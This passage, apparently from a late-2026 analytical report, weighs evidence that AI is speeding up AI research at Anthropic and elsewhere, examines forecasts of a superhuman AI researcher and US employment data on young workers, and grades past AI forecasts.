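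The agreement depends on labour and experiments mattering equally. If labour's weight were a quarter instead of a half, tripling the pace would take 3⁴ = 81 times as much labour, far more than anyone at Anthropic reports. METR's conclusion that AI is the main reason progress has doubled therefore conflicts with the strongest form of the argument about chips, in which the need for experiments leaves almost no room for extra labour to help. If METR is right, chips have not been that tight a limit so far, though they could become one as AI labour grows more plentiful.

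### The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, responded to METR's assessment within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. METR's figures give about the same result. If progress was 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old rate. Starting from METR's rounder figure of two and attributing 80 per cent of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8 = 1.74.

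Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They roughly define its arrival as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
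| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that an explosion occurs | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

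All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. OpenAI has a later and more modest goal of having an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028.

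The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement means less than it would if they were independent. Several rely on Anthropic's figures or its employees' impressions, and METR's report was the largest single influence on the new forecasts. At the low end of METR's range, with progress at 1.3 times the old rate, the same arithmetic gives an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for this year.

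In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's full model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. A result that unlikely under the model is reason to doubt both the model and the measurement, but the February forecast keeps the model and treats the measurement as correct. Adding a requirement that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May makes the forecast later. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

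In the typical February forecast run that survives the filter, AI's research taste in September already matched that of a median human researcher. But researchers at METR and OpenAI have found fault with AI's judgement. Although their complaints don't directly measure research taste, they suggest that the forecast overestimates today's systems.

The forecast puts the chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. If that happened, the reliability gap would largely close and firms could buy the drop-in remote worker that some economists expect, but many would take years to adopt it. A laboratory improving its own models has no such delay, since the people who build the new system are also its first users. A fast loop would therefore bring forward the danger of losing control by more than it would mass unemployment.

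### Google's different account

Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt reported that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

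A month later, by contrast, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which reports the interview, uses the term for AI that helps scientists to design, train and debug its successors. This is a much weaker idea than Good's.

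Both of Google's accounts could be true. Improvements get harder to find, so a company may need more and more research labour to keep the same pace. If AI supplies that labour, it is a major factor in progress even though progress has not sped up. But an interview is much weaker evidence than an internal measurement, and Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing changes since October.

The difference between Google and Anthropic is harder to explain, because both have strong models and use them heavily for programming. Anthropic may have reorganised its research around AI sooner. It may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like acceleration. METR considers this possible, and its lower estimate for all developers combined is consistent with it. Google's result makes it risky to treat one company's year as the pace of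 the whole field, though it does not refute METR's result.

### What would settle the question

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers a workshop CSET held in July 2025. It describes two views of AI's growing role in AI research. Some observers think full automation is coming, perhaps with a rapid rise in capabilities, while others see a mundane extension of the software tools researchers have always used. Both groups can accept that Anthropic has doubled its pace, but they should expect different things to happen next.

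If AI is only a better tool for researchers, it should raise the pace of AI progress once, and that boost should then level off or even fade as ideas get harder to find. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, the pace should keep rising, and Anthropic in late 2027 would be improving its models much more than twice as fast as it did before October 2025. Epoch AI has compared curves of both kinds on its own data, including a straight line that bends once and several curves that keep getting steeper. Over a single year they look much alike, particularly when the newest models score near the maximum on the tests. Another year of results, including those of unreleased models, would make the curves much easier to tell apart.

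A rising pace would not be enough if companies were also buying chips faster. The more direct measure is how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never occurs when the rate is in the slowest fifth of the range, but occurs 85 per cent of the time when it is in the fastest fifth. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could narrow the range considerably by giving their figures to an outside body, even without publishing them.

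Comparing companies would also help show whether AI caused Anthropic's pace to double. The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI have similar scores, so if AI was the cause, OpenAI should speed up by a similar amount once its researchers use agents as heavily. OpenAI now tracks its own version of the capabilities index alongside its counts of code and experiments. If those counts keep multiplying while the index rises at its old rate, the extra work is not producing many discoveries.

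The share of code that AI writes is a poor sign of a self-sustaining loop, because it can approach 100 per cent while people still make every important decision. Stronger evidence would be a company letting AI choose which experiments to run on its largest computing clusters and finding that it chose better than the company's best researchers. A bad choice can waste weeks of expensive computing, so a company is unlikely to hand over the decision just for show.

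## What employment data show so far

Evidence about jobs is public and comes out every month, whereas only a few companies have the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Nobody has found widespread job loss from AI in the United States. Economists have found a sharp relative fall in the number of young people working in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they disagree about the cause.

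### Few layoffs and few hires

Very few Americans are losing their jobs. In the week to 7 November, 200,000 people made a first claim for unemployment benefit. Lichtenberg reports that the four-week average, 195,000, was the lowest since the series began. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1 per cent of their employees. Unemployment that month was 4.2 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026).

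Hiring is much weaker. Employers hired 5.4 million people in September, a rate of 3.4 per cent, and total employment grew by only 29,000. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which people who have jobs tend to keep them but people looking for their first job have a hard time finding one.

In such a market, the most closely watched statistics could miss an early effect of AI. A firm that gives its junior work to AI can save money without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. Nobody files an unemployment claim over a job that a firm never advertised, and graduates who have never worked usually cannot claim benefits. Claims also rise and fall with storms, seasons and the wider economy, so Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) doubts that anyone could identify the effect of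 a technology spreading gradually through many workplaces.

Some firms say they are cutting jobs because of AI. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, reports a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. From January to October, employers blamed AI for 121,401 announced job cuts, about 20 per cent of the total. But most layoffs are never announced. At September's rate, American employers lay off about 16 million people in ten months, so the cuts blamed on AI come to less than 1 per cent of all layoffs. Even that may be too high, since an executive may would rather blame AI than admit that sales are poor. However, the count leaves out vacancies that firms decided not to fill.

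### Studies of the whole labour market

The largest recent estimate of missing jobs comes from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs* that the researchers projected white-collar employment to the present from its growth between 2005 and 2019. On that trend, the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but it has 31.9 million. The difference of 1.5 million is about 1 per cent of all American payroll jobs. The researchers think firms are failing to hire people rather than laying them off.

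This estimate depends heavily on how fast white-collar employment would otherwise have grown. If that growth had been a quarter of a percentage point a year slower after 2019, the expected total would be nearly 600,000 lower and the gap would shrink by more than a third. It is harder to dispute that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average, but it hardly changed elsewhere. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the decline.

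Headlines in early November also described "growing signs" that AI was hurting employment. In *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, Wilkins (2026) draws these signs from a Financial Times article about two analyses that had circulated on social media. In one, the financial researcher Eric Basmajian pointed out that productivity in the three industries that use AI most (information, professional services and finance) had grown by 5 per cent a year since 2022, up from 2.2 per cent before. The other, apparently an internal Goldman Sachs report, linked an industry's exposure to AI with rising unemployment in professional fields outside technology.

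Productivity is output divided by hours worked, so it rises when output grows or when firms cut staff. After four years at the faster rate, output per hour would be 11 per cent higher than at the old rate. That could mean the same staff producing 11 per cent more, or 10 per cent fewer staff producing the same amount. Basmajian's figures fit either explanation, and the Financial Times cautioned that they may partly reflect smaller workforces. They also cover only the United States, so they may partly reflect the country's recovery from the pandemic. The figures are weak evidence for the headlines, though they are consistent with an effect that has begun in a few industries.

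Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab reached a different result on 14 October, finding no connection between their measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the method of an earlier round. The researchers group workers by whether their jobs have high, medium or low exposure to AI, then track each group's share of employment and check what kind of work unemployed people used to do. If AI were destroying exposed jobs on a large scale, fewer people would hold such jobs and more of the unemployed would have come from them, but the researchers found neither in the earlier round.

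Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, also wrote in July that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", despite his chief executive's warnings about white-collar work (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). McCrory found that unemployment had not risen more among people whose jobs contain many tasks that customers use Claude to automate than among people whose jobs contain few. He does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027 either, because there is no occupation on the government's list in which Claude can handle every task.

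McCrory's comparison and Yale's check on the unemployed both leave out people looking for a first job, because statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job. Both methods should catch an accountant who loses a job to AI, but they would miss a graduate whom no accounting firm will hire. When Anthropic's economists looked at hiring instead, they found tentative evidence that it had slowed for people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations.

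### Recent graduates

If firms are replacing beginners with AI, new graduates should be among the first affected. In September 2026, Fairlie and Wu published the first results for that summer in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared each summer only with earlier summers.

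Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among young graduates did not jump in 2026. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates, who have the same qualifications, or young people without degrees, who face the same shortage of first jobs. Including "sidelined" graduates, who said they wanted a job but had not been searching for one, raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points, but the 2026 increase in this broader rate was not significant either. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that people can do from home.

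The same month, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reported clear harm to new graduates who had studied the subjects most exposed to AI. Their employment initially fell by five percentage points and their earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

The two findings can both be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so the loss shows up in earnings but not in unemployment. An average across all graduates can also hide a fall among those in the most exposed subjects. If they accounted for a fifth of graduates, a five-point fall among them would move the overall figure by only one point, too little for a household survey to detect reliably.

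### The payroll study

The best-known evidence of harm comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

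Their main comparison covers workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 per cent. In the three least exposed groups it grew by about 10 per cent. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there would now be 110 if those jobs had kept pace, but there are only 89:

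1 − 89 / 110 = 19%

Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in jobs with little exposure to AI, such as cleaning and manual work, rather than from losses in exposed jobs.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations rose by about 10 per cent. This contrast is the strongest part of the argument, because a general slump in fields such as software or customer service should have hurt experienced staff too.

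Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but did not push them out any faster than from other jobs. Employment losses were largest in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, with no similar pattern where they mostly use it as an aid to their own work. Beginners may be more affected because AI can supply the knowledge in textbooks and manuals, which is much of what they have to offer, while experienced staff also know things that nobody has written down.

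Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found almost the reverse in data up to 2025. They detected no effect on employment, but real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower in occupations that use AI heavily. Low-paid service workers were affected most, while top earners showed no significant effect. This does not fit well with the idea that AI mainly threatens well-paid office work, and it suggests that something other than AI may have been holding down low wages.

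The estimated employment gap has changed from one version of the payroll study to the next. The figure people usually quote is 16 per cent, from the November 2025 version by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), up from 13 per cent in data that ended two months earlier. Both figures came from a statistical model that removed shocks affecting a whole firm. A simple comparison without such a model put the gap at 15 per cent in July 2025 and 19 per cent eleven months later. The model has become less convincing, because its results changed more than the simple ones when the researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations, and their precision now varies with the choice of firms.

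Even if AI caused the entire gap, the shortfall in jobs would be far from mass unemployment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A shortfall of 21 jobs for every 100 among young workers in those groups comes to at most 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent over the period, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

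### Interest rates and the ageing of a cohort

The main rival explanation is that borrowing became expensive. In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet, both economists at Google, note that the US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked that March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. In the payroll study, almost half of the eventual fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service staff had happened by June 2023. For ChatGPT to have caused this, firms would have had to reorganise around an unreliable chatbot within half a year, before OpenAI had released a version for businesses.

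Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain how a general hiring freeze can look as if it affects only young workers. If an occupation with equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65 hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds replace them. In every older group, as many people age in as age out, so its size doesn't change.

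In their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used earlier research on how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates. The occupations that react most, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. After allowing for these differences, they still found that employment of the most exposed young workers fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. However, the interest rate research predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt office work.

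Once the model controls for shocks to whole firms, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and the researchers accept in their reply that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline that starts in 2024, since by then firms could buy AI products suited to their work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to the point about ageing by noting that the same gap appears among people aged 18 to 21, and in jobs that do not require a degree, where new workers start at more varied ages. They also stress that the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall.

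The widening gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single lasting cut in hiring could also produce it. If firms cut the number of beginners they hire by a fifth in 2022 and kept hiring at that lower level, the group aged 22 to 25, which contains roughly four years' worth of beginners, would be 5 per cent smaller after one year, 10 per cent after two and 20 per cent after four. The gap would widen steadily until 2026 although nothing new had happened since 2022. But interest rates alone would not explain why hiring failed to recover when they fell, so the cause would have to be more lasting. If the gap is still growing in late 2027, a single shock in 2022 will be a very hard explanation to defend.

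### Over-hiring, remote work and education

Fortune (2026) lists other possible causes that critics have named, including overhiring by technology firms and distortions from the pandemic and remote work. In the same article, Brynjolfsson responded that "whatever it is, it's not going away".

The over-hiring theory holds that exposed occupations grew too fast during the pandemic and are now returning to normal. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations did rise by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020, but it has since fallen by about 30 points. The fall had erased the pandemic gain by late 2022, and the remaining 17 points took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. Excluding computer occupations or technology firms also makes little difference. Over-hiring therefore explains the start of the decline better than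 its continuation.

Remote work is harder to dismiss as a cause. A beginner learns less from colleagues who are at home, so firms that work remotely may prefer experienced people. In the payroll data, allowing for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 to 15 points. But Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Fairlie and Wu's result for graduates, from a third set of data, also suggests a role for remote work. AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home, so the two causes are difficult to separate.

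Adjusting for education changes the gap most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar proportions of graduates, the gap halves to 9 points and is only weakly significant. Something unrelated to AI, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduate occupations. Alternatively, AI may be good at exactly the kind of knowledge that degrees provide, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. The researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data, so they treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range. They describe all their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI has caused.

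Two St. Louis Fed articles emphasise different causes of young people's weak employment. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) blames a shortage of new vacancies, which always hurts young people most. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* links 45 per cent of the fall in their employment rate to what it calls AI job demand. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* points out that employment has lagged among young adults at every level of education, including those who were never likely to enter an office job exposed to AI. AI may have worsened a bad job market for some young people without having caused it.

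### Whether the pattern holds outside the payroll sample

ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared it with the American Community Survey (ACS), a much larger household survey than the CPS. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the survey. The survey's 95 per cent interval runs from a 5.5-point loss to a 1.1-point gain, so sampling error alone cannot explain the difference.

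The two sources show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than others. A change in the survey's population weights may account for some of this difference. Without the weights, the national gap is 4.7 points. Young people whom ADP's clients would once have hired may also have found work at newer and smaller firms. The fall in office industries therefore looks real, but 19 per cent is probably much too high for the country as a whole.

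Some evidence suggests that exposed workers are losing jobs too. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to track AI-related job loss in California. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, this research gives suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed graduates, which the national payroll sample does not show.

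Danish records let economists compare people and workplaces that use AI with those that do not, instead of guessing AI use from occupations. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 2023 and 2024, according to Digital Applied (2026). In Iscenko and Curto Millet's summary of the results, AI had almost exactly no effect on earnings or hours, and workplaces that adopted it neither created nor destroyed more jobs than others. Employment of young people in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but the decline was unrelated to whether their employers used AI.

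The Danish data are the best evidence that the American pattern might have another cause, but they come from 2023 and 2024, when people were mostly using chatbots. Agents that can finish long tasks alone came later, so a Danish study of 2026 data could find something quite different.

### How large an effect the data could reveal

A finding of "no significant effect" is reassuring only if the study could have detected an effect worth worrying about. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance. An effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The table applies this rule to the comparisons between the most and least exposed workers aged 22 to 25.

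| Data | Estimated gap | 95% margin of error | Smallest gap the data would probably reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, 2022 to 2024 | 2 points | ±3 points | 5 points |
| ADP, November 2022 to June 2026 | 18 points | ±7 points | 10 points |
| ADP, allowing for education | 9 points | ±10 points | 15 points |

Even with payroll records covering millions of people, the researchers would often miss a gap of less than ten points, because they are comparing about 600 occupations that differ in many other ways. Once they control for education, they could easily miss a gap of 12 points.

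The CPS is much smaller than either source. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that this limits what it can show about narrow age groups. Suppose a survey reaches 2,000 recent graduates in the labour force each summer and 7 per cent are unemployed. The difference between two summers would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The survey would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of about 2.3 points, to 9.3 per cent. Results like Fairlie and Wu's can therefore rule out a collapse in graduate employment, but a one-point rise in unemployment could easily go unnoticed.

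Job advertisements reflect changes sooner but fluctuate widely. In Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), the shortfall in advertisements for the most exposed occupations, compared with the least exposed, shrank from 40 per cent in July to 29 per cent in September. The threat AI poses to jobs did not fall by a quarter in two months, so a single month's figure is weak evidence for or against fears of job loss.

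### What a recession could change

Firms have not yet been through a recession with today's AI. The last one in the United States was in 2020, before ChatGPT. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because in past automation, routine jobs disappeared mostly during recessions and did not come back. Goldman Sachs economists quoted by Cameron add that the losses were especially sharp when a recession followed a productivity boom.

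Jobs cut in a slump may stay lost because firms can try AI software before they rehire. Berger expects recessions to remain the main influence on unemployment.

Goldman estimates that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of American workers over the whole transition to AI, but does not expect much of that displacement soon. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman's economists forecast 2.4 per cent growth in 2027, no recession and another year of low hiring and low firing, with larger effects from AI only after that.

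The lack of disruption in today's statistics is compatible with that estimate. Nine per cent of payrolls is about 14 million people. If their displacement were spread evenly over ten years, it would add 120,000 layoffs a month to the present 1.6 million. The layoff rate would rise from 1 per cent to less than 1.1, which few people would notice. If half of the displacement came in a single 18-month recession, it would add 400,000 layoffs a month. Those 7 million people are about 4.5 per cent of payrolls, and their layoffs would come on top of the usual job losses in a recession. Unemployment could then pass the 10 per cent peak that followed the 2008 financial crisis, but it would stay that high only if displaced workers could not find new jobs once the economy recovered.

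## How forecasts from both sides have fared

The best-known forecast of job losses from AI came from Dario Amodei, who warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. Nobody can fully grade that forecast until May 2030. But many older forecasts have reached their dates, and people's errors about what AI can do have differed from their errors about how it affects the world.

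Among the sceptics, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the most careful record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that he had been a little too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 had considered him pessimistic.

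On the worried side, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. He was later the lead author of *AI 2027*. In 2022, a tournament asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction) about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

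The table also uses *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, and *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated which jobs computers could take over.

| Kind | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Etzioni's 80 respondents, 2016 | None expected superintelligence within ten years | Right |
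| Capability | AI researchers, 2016 | Even odds that AI could write good high-school essays by 2026 | Chatbots could do it by 2023 |
| Capability | Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxi that goes anywhere in a major city before 2032 | Disputed: Waymo came close in 2024, with remote human help |
| Capability | Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI agents that use a computer in 2025, and widespread AI assistants in 2026 | Right |
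| Capability | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI reached gold level that July |
| Capability | Cotra, January 2026 | Time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |
| Effects | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47% of US jobs at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two | Employment has grown, but they did not forecast job losses |
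| Effects | Hinton, 2016 | Hospitals should stop training radiologists | Wrong: demand is still growing |
| Effects | Executives, around 2017 | 18 promises about self-driving cars due by the end of 2025 | None kept |
| Effects | Brooks, 2018 | No driverless taxis in 50 big US cities before 2028 | Almost certainly right: Waymo aimed for ten this year |
| Effects | Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI propaganda splits the internet into separate political camps | Wrong |
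| Effects | Amodei, 2025 | Unemployment of 10 to 20% within one to five years | 4.2% in September; open until May 2030 |

### Predictions about what AI can do

As well as the gold medal, most of the tournament's participants failed to foresee how high AI would score on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given these four results a probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. Anyone who makes many forecasts will see some 10 per cent events happen, and a single misjudgement about the overall pace of progress could explain all four misses. Still, both groups underestimated AI's progress, and the superforecasters did so by more.

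AI researchers have moved their dates earlier too. Grace and colleagues asked them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents in 2016 gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061, and those in 2022 gave the same chance by 2060. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

The surveys also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the 2023 answer was 2116. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply by 2047, it is hard to see why some occupations would take another 69 years to automate. The wording of the question evidently affected the answers more than seven years of progress in AI did, so neither date deserves much weight. The change in answers between surveys is better evidence, because the wording stayed the same.

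Some of the people most worried about AI also underestimated how fast it would improve. In their early forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, Cotra and Tom Davidson assumed that algorithms would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective that puts the true figure at 200 per cent. At that rate, efficiency doubles in less than eight months rather than more than two and a half years.

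Forecasters have since largely caught up with AI progress. In a survey of predictions for the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 per cent, and the best score AI achieved was 40.7. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports one large miss, on a hacking benchmark where AI beat the median forecast by 20 points.

Cotra's predictions have been wrong in both directions. She was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores in 2025. Her January 2026 forecast of time horizons was too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) records that she gave only a 20 per cent chance to a time horizon above 40 hours, and METR's November measurement was roughly 40 hours. Her revised guess of more than 100 hours now looks too high.

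Kokotajlo's 2021 story has held up unusually well. It described companies losing interest in ever-larger models and instead letting models work longer, in organised groups, before answering, which is close to how today's agents work. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 entirely right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Accuracy was lower for later years, falling from seven out of nine predictions for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024.

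Brooks's record looks better in robotics than in language. He correctly predicted that a "next big thing" in AI would appear between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published the key idea, but he admits he had no idea it would be large language models. He was too hopeful about robots. He had thought it possible that by 2025 a robot in a laboratory could carry a parcel from a van into a house, but *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) reports no plausible demonstration of this.

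Brooks's grades also benefit from the form of his predictions. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they can fail only if it happens sooner. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have a nearly perfect score. When Waymo began running taxis without drivers in San Francisco, eight years ahead of his date, Brooks did not concede that he was wrong, because remote staff still help the cars out of trouble. He is right about the remote staff, but passengers have little reason to care whether the cars get that help.

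### Predictions about what AI does to the world

Geoffrey Hinton predicted that machines would soon read scans better than people, and he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. His forecast was close to the truth. By 2020 even Oren Etzioni accepted that AI could analyse medical images with superhuman accuracy. But Hinton's advice was bad, and hospitals that followed it would now be short of staff. He said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis.

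Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, and an algorithm extended those judgements to 702. The 47 per cent is the share of American employment in occupations that the algorithm gave a more than 70 per cent chance of being automatable. Frey and Osborne explicitly did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, though most people who quote them are less careful. American employers have added more than 20 million jobs since 2013, which refutes the popular claim that nearly half of jobs would disappear but does not refute Frey and Osborne's own forecast.

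Their ranking of occupations has aged worse. It gave accountants a 94 per cent probability of automation and taxi drivers 89 per cent, but mathematicians and software application developers less than 5 per cent. AI has since advanced fastest in programming and mathematics. Lists of jobs that AI will supposedly never threaten therefore deserve as much suspicion as forecasts of mass unemployment.

Amodei's forecast is hard to grade because he said only that AI "could" have these effects and gave no probability. Lichtenberg quotes Richard Hanania, who thinks "you have to try really hard to see any progression toward that point". For it to come true, unemployment would have to rise by nearly six percentage points by May 2030, putting about ten million more Americans out of work. Unemployment rose almost that much between 2007 and 2009, so the forecast could still come true, though a recession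 might then be much of the cause.

Amodei has since emphasised the opposite possibility, that people will stay busy with the part of each job that AI cannot do. The two views are consistent if machines later take over that part too. But a forecaster who describes both outcomes without saying how likely each is can claim success either way.

Kokotajlo's clearest mistakes were also about effects. He expected that by 2026 there would be a flood of AI propaganda and separate technology for people of different politics. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had been "probably just wrong" about this, though he thinks the true influence of bots is hard to measure. He also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did. *AI 2027* made similar mistakes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an August review by the scenario's own team,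 found that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and that the largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

Kokotajlo rejects the idea that he generally overrates the speed of AI's effects. In 2021 he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026, and by his count the number is already in the billions. He also predicted, correctly so far as anyone can tell, that AI would not yet have raised economic growth. Just as Kokotajlo underestimated chatbot use, Cotra was much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue in 2025, according to Planned Obsolescence.

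### Etzioni's four warning signs

In 2020 Etzioni named four developments that should make people start to worry. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces his essay with a critic's replies.

Etzioni wrote that it would be a warning sign if Amazon's Alexa could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. When he told Alexa that a trophy did not fit in his bag "because it is too large" and asked what to do, it could not answer. Chatbots have been able to hold such conversations since about 2023, so this sign has appeared.

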